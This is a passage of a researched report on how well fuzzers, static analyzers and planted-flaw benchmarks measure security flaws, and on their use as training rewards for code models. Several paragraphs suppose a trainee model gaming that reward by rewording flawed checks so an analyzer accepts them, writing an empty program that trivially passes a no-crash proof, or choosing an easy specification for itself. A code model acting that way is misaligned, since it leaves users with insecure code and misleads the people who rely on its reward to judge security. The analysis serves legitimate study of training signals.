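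The machines in this study were hypothetical. Böhme and Falk divided the recorded times by the number of machines and assumed that the machines shared every discovery instantly, so real fuzzing would need more machines. For three of the six programs fuzzed with AFL, even exponential growth in the number of machines did not maintain a steady rate of new discoveries. But in the XML library libxml2, coverage rose unexpectedly after a long period of slow growth. A plateau can therefore end without any change to the tool, although the formulas do not predict this.

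Security practitioners who replied to the study mostly concluded that people should improve their fuzzers instead of buying more machines. One pointed out that a flaw isn't equally hard for every fuzzer to find, since a fuzzer that knows the grammar of its input can reach the same code with a fraction of the computation. For training, this suggests that when an attacker stops finding flaws, giving it new kinds of input or new checks will usually achieve more than running it for longer.

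### Silences that came from the tool

In *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine fuzzers on 18 standard benchmarks. Some reached a plateau early while others kept finding bugs. Code coverage could also stay flat while measures of bug finding were still changing, so a flat coverage curve doesn't show that the search is over.

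Fuzzers have gone much longer without finding flaws in real projects. In December 2024, a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux desktops and had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, GStreamer had only two active test drivers, which covered about 19% of its code. By comparison, the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 drivers, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage.

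The PDF library Poppler had better coverage, about 60% with 16 drivers, but fuzzing still missed a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format that Ubuntu's document viewer also relied on. OSS-Fuzz's build left out DjVuLibre, and the flaw let an attacker take over the computer with a malicious file. In the image library Exiv2, vulnerabilities kept turning up after more than three years of fuzzing, because testers of media formats tend to focus on the code that reads files and neglect the code that writes them.

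Changing the fuzzing setup can quickly reveal new flaws after earlier testing has stopped finding them. In *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick*, Gaynor describes adding these two image programs to OSS-Fuzz in December 2017 and February 2018. People had already fuzzed and audited both widely, and one experienced tester thought that no trivial flaws were left. OSS-Fuzz found security issues within hours of adding each program, and eventually found more than 425.

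Language models have also found flaws in heavily fuzzed code. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep, an agent built on a language model, had found a memory error in the database engine SQLite shortly before the flawed code reached an official release. SQLite's own tests and OSS-Fuzz had missed it, and 150 hours of computing time with AFL also failed to find it. OSS-Fuzz's driver had left out the extension that contained the flaw, so the driver was again part of the reason fuzzing found nothing. The same month, the OSS-Fuzz team reported 26 vulnerabilities found with test drivers that language models had helped write. One, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for about two decades.

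A fuzzer can run code many times and still miss a flaw in it. In an example from GitHub, a fuzzer ran a function 1,910 times without a crash, although the function divides by zero when one field of a web request equals exactly 4,312. Coverage feedback can't guide the fuzzer to that number, because every other value takes the same branch. Other flaws need larger inputs or longer runs than fuzzers usually allow. One in libxml2 needs an input larger than 2 gigabytes, while AFL's limit is about 1 megabyte. Another, in Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, but fuzzers usually limit each run to well under a second.

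The flaw may also not cause a crash. Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a Java logging library, let outsiders run their own code by getting a program to log certain text. OSS-Fuzz announced improvements for catching it in December 2021, and in 2022 began searching for more types of flaws beyond memory errors. FALCON's detectors have the same role.

Sometimes a fuzzer stops finding flaws because it isn't running. About 9.4% of OSS-Fuzz builds fail, according to a study that Kato and colleagues cite, and GitHub warns that developers may go on believing their project is protected. In training, the equivalent is an attack that never reaches the program's code.

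GitHub's examples are projects where fuzzing had failed, so they don't show how common such failures are. Another study that Kato and colleagues cite gives a broader figure, a median of 324 days from the introduction of an OSS-Fuzz bug to its fix. Developers usually fixed a bug within about two days of its discovery, so most of that time passed before the bug was found. Some of the delay may have come before the projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, when it couldn't have found the bugs.

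### The pesticide paradox and the value of a quiet fuzzer

The software tester Boris Beizer described a *pesticide paradox*, in which every method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler ones that it doesn't work against. Developers fix what the fuzzer finds, so the remaining bugs are increasingly those it is bad at finding, even if those bugs haven't changed. Böhme and Falk similarly note that after developers fix the reported bugs, the same resources find fewer new ones. Programmers can also make a program harder to fuzz without making it safer.

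Fuzzing has still worked despite the paradox. By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues) examined 23,907 bugs from 316 projects and concluded that OSS-Fuzz often finds bugs quickly and that developers often fix them quickly. Google (2017) reported that OSS-Fuzz often caught a new bug within hours. The fall from 36% to about 2% in Shirai and colleagues' data is what one would expect if the first sessions cleared a backlog of easy flaws and later ones mostly caught new mistakes.

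A plateau is also a reasonable guide to what the same fuzzer would find next. In an experiment that Kato and colleagues describe, researchers stopped 24-hour runs 6 to 12 hours early, based on signs of a coverage plateau and predictions of where vulnerabilities might be. They missed fewer than 0.5 bugs on average.

Once a fuzzer stops finding flaws, the software therefore has real protection against outsiders who use similar tools. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing for a month on 25,000 machines, then uses a hundred times as many and finds and fixes five critical bugs. By their rule, an outsider with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more in a month. The protection can be much weaker against a different tool. A researcher found the 29 GStreamer vulnerabilities without millions of machines, by looking at code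 that the two existing drivers had hardly reached.

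## What mutation testing and planted flaws show about measuring an attacker

When a fuzzer finds nothing, the people running it need to know how often it misses flaws. They can find out by planting flaws in a program and counting how many the fuzzer catches. Software testers have long judged their tests this way, and have also studied whether artificial faults give the same results as real ones.

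### How mutation testing works

Mutation testing makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, and runs the program's tests on every mutant. A test catches a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. The teaching notes *Lecture 2* use a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. It returns `a` if `a < b`, and otherwise returns `b`. The table shows how two tests do on three mutants of this function.

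| Change to the function | Test with a = 2, b = 1 | Test with a = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `a < b` becomes `a > b` | Caught | Caught |
| Comparison deleted, so it always returns b | Missed | Caught |
| `a < b` becomes `a <= b` | Missed | Missed |

The *mutation score* is the percentage of mutants that the tests catch. No test can catch the last mutant, because it can choose a different answer from the original only when a and b are equal, and then both answers are the same number. Testers call this an *equivalent mutant* and try to leave it out of the score. Without it, the first test scores 50% and the second 100%. In real programs, some equivalent mutants are always counted by mistake, since no procedure can decide in every case whether two programs do the same thing.

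Programmers' mistakes are often more complicated than one wrong symbol, so mutation testing relies on the *coupling effect*. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) describes this as the claim that tests able to detect simple faults will very probably detect complex ones too.

### From mutants to an attacker's miss rate

The same count works for an attacker if programs with known flaws replace the mutants. An attacker that catches 80 of 100 planted flaws has a 20% miss rate on them. The results of filtering and training depend on this rate and on the false-alarm rate, which requires a separate count on safe programs.

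If the attacker misses 20 of 100 planted flaws, its true miss rate on flaws of that kind could be anywhere from about 13% to 29% because of chance alone. In the earlier example, where 40% of the trainee's programs were flawed and the attacker flagged 10% of the safe ones, between 9% and 18% of the code that passed would be flawed. The error can be larger if the planted flaws are easier to find than the trainee's own. If the attacker misses half of the trainee's flaws, 27% of the passing code is flawed, and planting more flaws of the same kind would not reveal this.

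A planted flaw can also be harmless, like an equivalent mutant, if someone removes a safety check that another part of the program repeats. The attacker is right to judge this program safe, but this is counted as a miss. *Peer Pressure* avoided the problem by requiring a working exploit for every planted flaw.

An attacker that runs code may miss a flaw because it never reaches the flawed code, or because it reaches that code and doesn't notice anything wrong. A miss rate alone doesn't distinguish between these causes. For fuzzers, *Mutation Analysis* calls mutants "stubborn" if they survive even though the fuzzer has reached the changed code, and "immortal" if a weak check, such as waiting for a crash, can never catch them. A flaw that lets one customer read another's records would usually be immortal, and longer fuzzing would not help.

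### Whether mutants stand in for real faults

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues examined 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they compared a set of tests that missed it with the same set after the developers had added or improved a test to expose it. They then ran both sets on mutants of the repaired code, about 230,000 in all. For 73% of the faults, the improved set also caught at least one more mutant than the original set, as the coupling effect predicts.

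Some of this agreement arises because a test that runs more code catches more flaws of every kind. On average, tests that reached new code caught 28 additional mutants, compared with only two for tests that reached no new code. Of the tests that reached no new code, 40% caught no additional mutants.

The other 95 faults had no matching mutant. Just and colleagues judged that stronger or additional mutation rules could have covered 32 of them, but saw no obvious rule for the remaining 63. Most of those 63 came from the programmer using the wrong algorithm, and a few came from numbers too large or too small for the computer to represent.

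A security tester would recognize one of the 32, in which a charting library inserted text into a web page without escaping its special characters. The same omission can let an outsider run scripts in a visitor's browser. The standard mutation rules change operators and delete statements, but they don't remove a protective call from the middle of an expression, so tests could have a perfect mutation score without checking for this mistake.

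Just and colleagues also found that automatically generated test sets with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real fault. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) objected that the earlier study had not held the number of tests fixed. A larger set of tests catches more mutants and more real faults, so both numbers can rise together even if mutation scores are a poor measure of how well tests detect real faults.

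One study used thousands of random test sets for each of 231 Java faults and 68 C faults. When the sets varied in size, the correlation between mutation score and fault detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75. When all the sets were the same size, the correlation fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

Still, for 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults, the top tenth of test sets by mutation score found the fault significantly more often than random sets of the same size. The average improvement for these faults was 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C. Papadakis and colleagues therefore conclude that mutants are a good guide for improving tests but a poor substitute for real faults in experiments.

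Their explanation is that only about 1% of the mutants behaved much like the real fault in question. Half of the faults had at least one very close match, but that mutant counted no more toward the score than any of the many irrelevant ones. A catch rate over a large, mixed collection of planted flaws could have the same weakness. The effect of the number of tests probably applies to attackers too, since an attacker with more probes or computing time will catch more flaws of most kinds, as FALCON's did.

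### Mutants that developers work against

Google has used mutation testing since 2014. When a programmer submits a change for review, the system shows some of the mutants that the existing tests failed to catch, at most one per line and seven per file. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues studied almost 15 million of these mutants in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021). They also generated mutants of the code before and after the fix for each of 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google.

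For 70% of the bugs, the tests that existed before the fix would have missed at least one mutant that the tests that came with the fix would have caught. If the system had shown the programmer that mutant in time, the programmer might have written a test that prevented the bug. Just and colleagues found a similar figure, 73%, in quite different software.

Petrović and colleagues then read 50 of the bugs that had no such mutant. Better mutation rules could have helped with 27, but no obvious rule existed for the other 23, which included subtle configuration changes and mistakes in the specification. If the sample is typical, about 14% of all the bugs had no obvious mutation rule. Mutants can show whether tests check that an algorithm is written correctly, but not whether it was the right algorithm. Many security flaws are of the second type. For example, a web service that never checks who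 is allowed to read a record may do exactly what its programmer intended.

The developers in the study saw the mutants before writing tests to catch them, and could have written narrow tests that caught only those mutants. But the more often a file had received mutants, the less likely new mutants in it were to survive (a rank correlation of −0.50), so the tests were useful beyond the mutants that had prompted them. Because the new mutants came from the same five rules as the old ones, this doesn't show that the tests got better at finding other kinds of fault. Google's reviewers also rejected poor tests written only to catch a mutant, and a model trained on an automatic reward has no reviewer to do that.

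According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), developers at Google at first considered only 15% of mutants worth a test. Filtering rules based on their feedback, along with better selection, raised this to 89%. An unfiltered score would have mostly counted changes that nobody needed to catch.

Meta's system aims its mutants at one type of problem, which is closer to what a security test needs. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, gave a language model descriptions of past privacy bugs and had it introduce similar ones into 10,795 pieces of Android code. This produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed all the existing tests. The model then tried to write tests to catch these mutants, and succeeded with 571. Almost half of these tests ran no lines of code that the existing tests had missed, so they would not have increased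 code coverage.

Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed for usefulness. However, they judged only 36% of the tests they rated for relevance to be possibly or definitely about privacy. Asking a model for a particular kind of flaw therefore doesn't guarantee a test that targets it.

Many of the mutants contained no flaw. About a quarter of the 9,095 were identical to the original code. When Foster and colleagues checked 381 of the others by hand, 36% behaved like the original. In 93 of the 381, the model generating the mutants had only added a comment, such as one describing a bug that wasn't in the code. A second language model, used to detect equivalent mutants, made errors because of these comments and found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. When simple rules first removed identical code and added comments, the rules and the model together found 96%.

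Such mutants could distort the measurement by giving a less reliable attacker the better score. If the only thing wrong with a program is a misleading comment, an attacker that runs the code would pass it, which would count as a miss. A learned detector might rely on the comment and flag the program, which would count as a catch.

Two recent papers caution that mutants may not represent real mistakes well. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutation rules may produce too many simple errors in arithmetic and logic, and too few in algorithms and data structures. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that researchers can't tell from a mutation rule's design whether its mutants behave like real faults, so they have to measure this for each kind of software. This is hard to measure when real faults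 are scarce. Other researchers could reproduce only 52% of the faults in the deep learning collections that the paper cites.

### LAVA and the 2% figure

Security researchers have the same shortage. One earlier team took about six months to assemble 14 well-documented real vulnerabilities for testing tools. In *LAVA* (2016), Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues pointed out that this shortage kept anyone from measuring how many flaws a tool missed, and they built a system that plants flaws automatically.

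LAVA runs a C program on an ordinary file and looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses. It then picks a later point in the run, such as a memory copy, and adds code that corrupts the operation if four of those bytes have a particular value ("lava" in one example). Each planted flaw comes with a file that triggers it, which proves that the flaw is real. Planting one in a program of about 11,000 lines took around 15 seconds.

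The researchers tried two well-known tools, which they didn't name. One was a fuzzer, and the other used symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would reach a given point in the program. In the first test, each copy of a program had one flaw, and they varied how many of the roughly 4.3 billion possible four-byte values would trigger it. Each row of the table covers 10 to 14 flaws.

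| Values that trigger the flaw | Found by the fuzzer | Found by symbolic execution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4.3 billion | 0% | 8% |
| 1 in 34 million | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 262,144 | 9% | 9% |
| 1 in 2,048 | 79% | 21% |
| 1 in 16 | 75% | 0% |

The same fuzzer had a miss rate of 100% or about 20%, depending on a number the researchers chose. Symbolic execution did slightly better than the fuzzer on the hardest triggers and much worse on the easiest.

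The second test put 2,265 flaws into four small Unix programs, and the two tools together found 41, or about 2%. NYU Tandon's announcement, *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder*, reported that "many popular bug finders detect merely 2 percent of vulnerabilities," but the paper had tested only two tools on one kind of memory error. Most of the flaws, 2,136, were in a single program, `who`, where the tools found 18. In the other three programs they found 23 of 129, or 18%.

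Many of the flaws in `who` also shared a spot in the code, and the symbolic execution tool could find only one flaw per spot. The 2% therefore depends heavily on how the researchers distributed the flaws and which ones they counted as separate. They didn't try to measure false alarms. They also doubted that LAVA's method could ever plant logic errors, cryptographic flaws or timing leaks, like the one in Django that FALCON's reward can't detect.

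### Planted and real flaws in the same programs

LAVA's test programs became a common way to compare fuzzers. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) examined whether fuzzers that did well on them also did well at finding real flaws. The study ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted flaws, using more than 83 years of computing time. Most of the programs came from Rode0day, a bug-finding competition that used newer versions of LAVA. Three of the original programs also had 50 publicly reported real vulnerabilities between them.

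The fuzzers triggered 3,421 different planted flaws but none of the 50 real ones. A tool could therefore do very well on planted flaws and still miss every known real flaw in the same software.

One reason is that LAVA plants flaws on or near the path that ordinary inputs take, because it follows the program as it processes a normal file. The real vulnerabilities were mostly much farther from that path. Fuzzers reach that path quickly but may take a very long time to get to rarely used code.

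Another reason is that the planted flaws resembled one another. Most were triggered by a particular four-byte value, which had to appear somewhere in the compiled program. In one set of day-long runs, the fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted flaws. When Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of the constants in each program to try as input, it found 655. Such lists are a normal aid in fuzzing, but here they worked mainly because of how LAVA builds its flaws. Even with the lists, AFL still found none of the real flaws.

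The competition's organizers had tried to make the flaws harder to find. Bundt and colleagues added a type that depends on an equation with three input values, such as x · y − z = C, where C is a fixed number. Some fuzzers set x and y to zero, which again left a single value to match. The harder flaws in the competition typically took about three hours to find, compared with a minute for the easy ones in LAVA's original set, so a day of fuzzing was still more than enough.

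Planted flaws are not necessarily too easy. Andrews (2005) found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while mutants were similar to real ones. Only one of the programs had real faults, so the finding may not be general. Still, it means that a score on planted flaws can't safely be read as an upper or lower limit on how well an attacker finds real ones.

The 50 real vulnerabilities may also have been unusually hard to find, because they were in widely used programs whose developers had presumably fixed many easier ones already. A code model's new programs have not been through that process, so their flaws might be easier to find than those 50, though the experiment doesn't show that they would be as easy to find as LAVA's.

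Benchmarks of real bugs avoid some of these problems. Bundt and colleagues mention Magma, a carefully assembled collection, but note that such collections are still fairly small. Known bugs are also a biased sample, because somebody's tool or method has already found them. A benchmark made from them may favor similar tools.

### Why the score can stay high while the attacker fails

A high score on planted flaws is still useful evidence that the attacker is running properly, reaches the code and recognizes these kinds of flaw. GStreamer's developers could not have concluded that much from seven quiet years in OSS-Fuzz. If a new version of the attacker catches more of the same flaws with the same computing time, it has probably improved on those kinds. A low score can be even more informative, because an attacker that misses most planted SQL injections will probably also miss most of the trainee's,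 and the trainee will get full reward for them.

The score is harder to apply to a different mix of flaws. Suppose an attacker catches 95% of SQL injections and 20% of faulty path checks. On a test set with 90 SQL injections and 10 faulty path checks, it would catch 87.5% of the flaws. If the trainee makes both mistakes equally often, the same attacker would catch only 57.5% of the trainee's flaws.

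Attackers already discussed have performed differently on different datasets. CodeQL missed a much larger share of the flaws in Dai and colleagues' sample than of those in CWEval's test cases, and SecCodePRM was far more accurate on PrimeVul than on another dataset.

Even a test set that matches the trainee's flaws perfectly at the start will stop matching them during training. As the idealized example showed, a frozen attacker misses a growing share of the flaws the trainee still writes. But its score on the original test set would stay the same, since neither the attacker nor the test set changes. So a score measured before training indicates which flaws the reward will penalize, but not what share of the remaining flawed programs the attacker will miss.

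Evasion would widen this gap. A trainee that learned to word its checks so that a static analyzer accepts them would produce a kind of flaw that the test set may not contain. Foster and colleagues generate new mutants each time they run their system, because old ones may no longer apply after the code changes. New mutants would also fit a trainee's current programs, but they would still contain the mistakes that the mutation tool inserts, which may be quite different from the ones the trainee has learned to make.

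## What is known about models in use

The training experiments used small open models, while many programmers use much larger commercial ones. Companies and researchers regularly test how often those larger models write flawed code. These tests give a fair idea of how secure the code is, but little evidence about whether training against an attacker affected its security.

### Veracode's scores

Veracode, which sells security scanners, has run the longest series of these tests. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks covering four programming languages and four types of flaw, with five tasks for each combination. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do but does not mention security. Every function has a safe and an unsafe solution, and Veracode's own static analyzer checks which one the model wrote.

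In spring, 55% of the answers passed. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put the rate at 56% in July. On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since 2025, to 62%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%. Veracode called this a record and gave the previous high as 68%, but it had reported 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini a year earlier (Veracode, 2025). The difference between 72% and 73% is about one task out of 80, so the best score has hardly changed.

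The average is also hard to compare over time, because Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that some of the rise may have occurred because stronger models were added. A comparison within one product line avoids this problem. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% in the summer, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, so Opus 5.5 gained 11 points, or about nine tasks.

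The table combines Veracode's spring figures with the July and October figures that Vonk lists.

| Share that passed | Spring | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Average of the four | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Veracode's overall rate | 55% | 56% | 62% |

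Cross-site scripting means putting untrusted text into a web page in a way that lets it run as a script. The fix is usually one safe function call, or a framework that makes the text harmless by default. Log injection means writing untrusted text, unfiltered, to a log file, where it can forge entries. To avoid it, the programmer has to know which data came from a user and follow it through the program. Vonk and Veracode both conclude that models are improving only where recognizing a familiar pattern is enough.

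That conclusion may be too pessimistic about the newest models, because the numbers in the table are inconsistent. Each type of flaw has 20 tasks, so the four rates should average to the overall rate, but in October they averaged 50% while the overall rate was 62%. To score 73%, Opus 5.5 must have passed at least 46% of the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks, even if it passed all the others. Vonk noticed the mismatch and suggests that Veracode may weight the tasks in some unpublished way. Alternatively, the rates by type may include the many older models Veracode has tested. In that case, 18 new models would barely change those rates, even if they did much better on the harder flaws.

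A pass also means only that one static analyzer raised no alert. Veracode reports that nearly all the code compiles, but code that compiles may still not do its task. The analyzer can miss flaws, as CodeQL did in Dai and colleagues' sample, and it can raise false alarms. False alarms seem especially likely for log injection, since a short function doesn't show whether another part of the program has already cleaned the text being logged.

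### Tests that also require working code

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report published a study that counted an answer as successful only if it worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. Checkmarx, another company that sells security tools, paid for the study but said it had not designed the tests or influenced the conclusions. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the results on 200 tasks for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks came from CyberSecEval, which uses short pieces of code, and SusVibes, which uses real projects with past vulnerabilities.

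The models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw. On one of the two benchmarks, the model that most often wrote correct code had the worst security score.

Kabanov also tried several ways of getting safer code without retraining:

| What the model had to do | Effect |
|---|---|
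| Follow good security practice | 1 to 8 points better on the SusVibes tasks |
| Reason harder | No safer, and half as many working solutions |
| Describe the likely threats first | 43% to 49% working and secure |
| Describe the threats, then review the code for security | 47% to 56% working and secure |

The last two used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. The result for harder reasoning is surprising, because Veracode found that OpenAI's reasoning models did unusually well. GPT-5 scored 70% in late 2025, while a version without reasoning scored 52%, according to MSP Channel's *Why LLMs are plateauing*. The two GPT-5 versions may also differ in their training, and Veracode does not check whether the code works. Reasoning may therefore help up to a point, and extra effort on a large project may mostly lead to unfinished work.

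Kabanov's measure counts an answer as secure if it avoids the targeted flaw, but the answer may contain a different one, so the true share of secure answers could be lower than 24% to 36%. But the tasks were designed to invite mistakes, and ordinary programming may offer fewer chances to make them. Neither this study nor Veracode's estimates what share of the AI-written code in real products is flawed.

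Academic benchmarks with working exploits also show a large gap between how often generated code works and how often it both works and withstands attack. On the 84 BaxBench tasks that Lunghi and colleagues used, 66% of the applications that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote worked, but only 39% both worked and withstood the exploits. That 39% may still have flaws that the exploits did not target.

### Finding flaws and writing fewer of them

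While these scores changed slowly, models got much better at attacking software. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations to secure their own programs. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The group found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

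Epoch AI's findings concern attacks on existing software, not the code that Mythos Preview writes, so they don't show whether a model that is good at finding flaws also writes fewer of them. More direct evidence comes from Kabanov, who found several cases in which a model named the right defense in its planning notes and then wrote the program without it. Models also repeated vulnerabilities that had been public before their training.

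Applying the same knowledge in a separate step does help. Adding a security review raised the range in Kabanov's study from 43–49% to 47–56%, and DeepSeek's share of secure programs rose by 11 points when Lunghi and colleagues asked it to criticize and revise its own code. Both gains are modest and come from comparing a model with itself, so they don't show whether the models that find the most flaws also write the safest code.

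Reinforcement learning can strengthen a defense that a model already knows and sometimes uses. If a model writes working, secure code in 30% of its attempts at a task, all eight attempts in a group would fail only about 6% of the time, so GRPO would nearly always have a good program to reward. At 12.6%, the October rate for log injection, all eight would fail about a third of the time. Real tasks vary more than this, and a model may succeed every time on some and never on others. It would learn nothing from the reward on those tasks.

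A strong flaw finder could supply that reward, and would probably miss fewer flaws than the static analyzers and small detectors in the published experiments. Its false alarms could be a problem, though, because a training algorithm would penalize the safe program, whereas a person can discard the bad report. NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, which discusses a flaw-finding product that Anthropic released in February 2026, quotes Justin Cappos, a professor who helped design DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. He said that such tools had handled complex vulnerabilities better than expected, but that many of the bug reports AI produces were "a lot of junk."

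### What the scores reveal about training

The developers give no account alongside these scores of whether they used security checks to reward the models or filter their training data. Outsiders have made conflicting guesses. Veracode's spring update states that training feedback typically doesn't cover security, because secure and insecure code often pass the same functional tests. MSP Channel's article suggests that OpenAI may have trained its reasoning models on good examples of secure code, or taught them to consider security explicitly. Neither cites a developer's description of the training.

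The pattern of results is consistent with either training against a static analyzer or newer training data. A model trained against an analyzer might well improve first on cross-site scripting, where switching to a safe function clears the alert. Newer training data could produce the same improvement, since modern web frameworks make the safe version the default. Comparing models from a single developer is no clearer, because they differ in size, reasoning and much else. Veracode scored OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini at 72% in October 2025, saw no meaningful gain from GPT-5.1 and 5.2 over the older GPT-4.1, and then scored GPT-5.5 at 68% and GPT-6-Sol at 73%.

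The low scores, like the high ones, would be evidence about whether attacker-based training works only if the developers had used it. To measure its effect, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in the security signal and test both with a held-out examiner. Veracode and Kabanov tested finished products, so their figures can't replace that experiment.

### Machine-checked proof as a different signal

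All the attackers discussed so far can miss flaws in a program. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program has a stated property. A person or a model writes the proof, and a small, separate program called a kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz. Such proofs used to take experts years. The researchers took the libraries' existing test drivers and turned each driver's expected result into a mathematical statement about the compiled program, which Claude then tried to prove for every input.

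EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 drivers, the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to a model of a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running under Linux on a RISC-V processor. The work took a few weeks.

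The attempts at proof also exposed flaws, because a false statement can't be proved. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in the XML library libexpat. Fuzzing can miss bugs because it tests only some inputs, but a finished proof covers even an input that a fuzzer would need billions of guesses to hit.

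A proof guarantees only the property it states. In the SQL injection example, the search page lists everybody's items and exits normally, so a valid proof that it never crashes would not prevent that attack. If a driver reaches only part of a library, as the two in GStreamer do, the proof covers only that part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right property and the right model of the system. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this, but the point is sound.

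A proof about a program may not hold on a processor other than the one it models. When a program divides a whole number by zero, an x86 processor raises an error that normally stops the program, while a RISC-V processor returns a fixed value and carries on. Unless the compiler adds a check, a proof that the program never crashes on RISC-V would not rule out that crash on an x86 server. The x86 instructions are harder to model, but far more deployed software uses them, and proofs for x86 are starting to appear. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program running under Linux.

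A checked proof used as a reward for a code model would have almost the opposite errors from an exploit. A proof shows that the stated flaw is absent, but a failed attempt at one shows little, because the program may be safe but hard to reason about. Anthropic's project also had statements it could not prove, which the company is publishing. Requiring a proof would penalize some safe programs and might push the model toward simpler code that is easier to verify.

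The trainee would no longer benefit from rewording a flaw, but it could benefit from writing an empty program, which never crashes. The property would therefore also have to specify what the code should do. This is possible for some software. According to OpenNET, for example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard. Most programming requests have no such standard, so someone would have to write a precise specification for each training task. If the trainee wrote its own, it could choose one that is easy to satisfy.

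The effort needed to produce proofs is another obstacle. According to OpenNET, the project's proofs total about 180 million lines, and the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions takes roughly 600,000. Le and colleagues' training runs used about 32,000 tasks, counting repeats, with several programs for each. Programs written for training tasks are usually much shorter than these libraries, and proofs are getting easier to produce, but the project verified existing software and did not test proof as a training signal.
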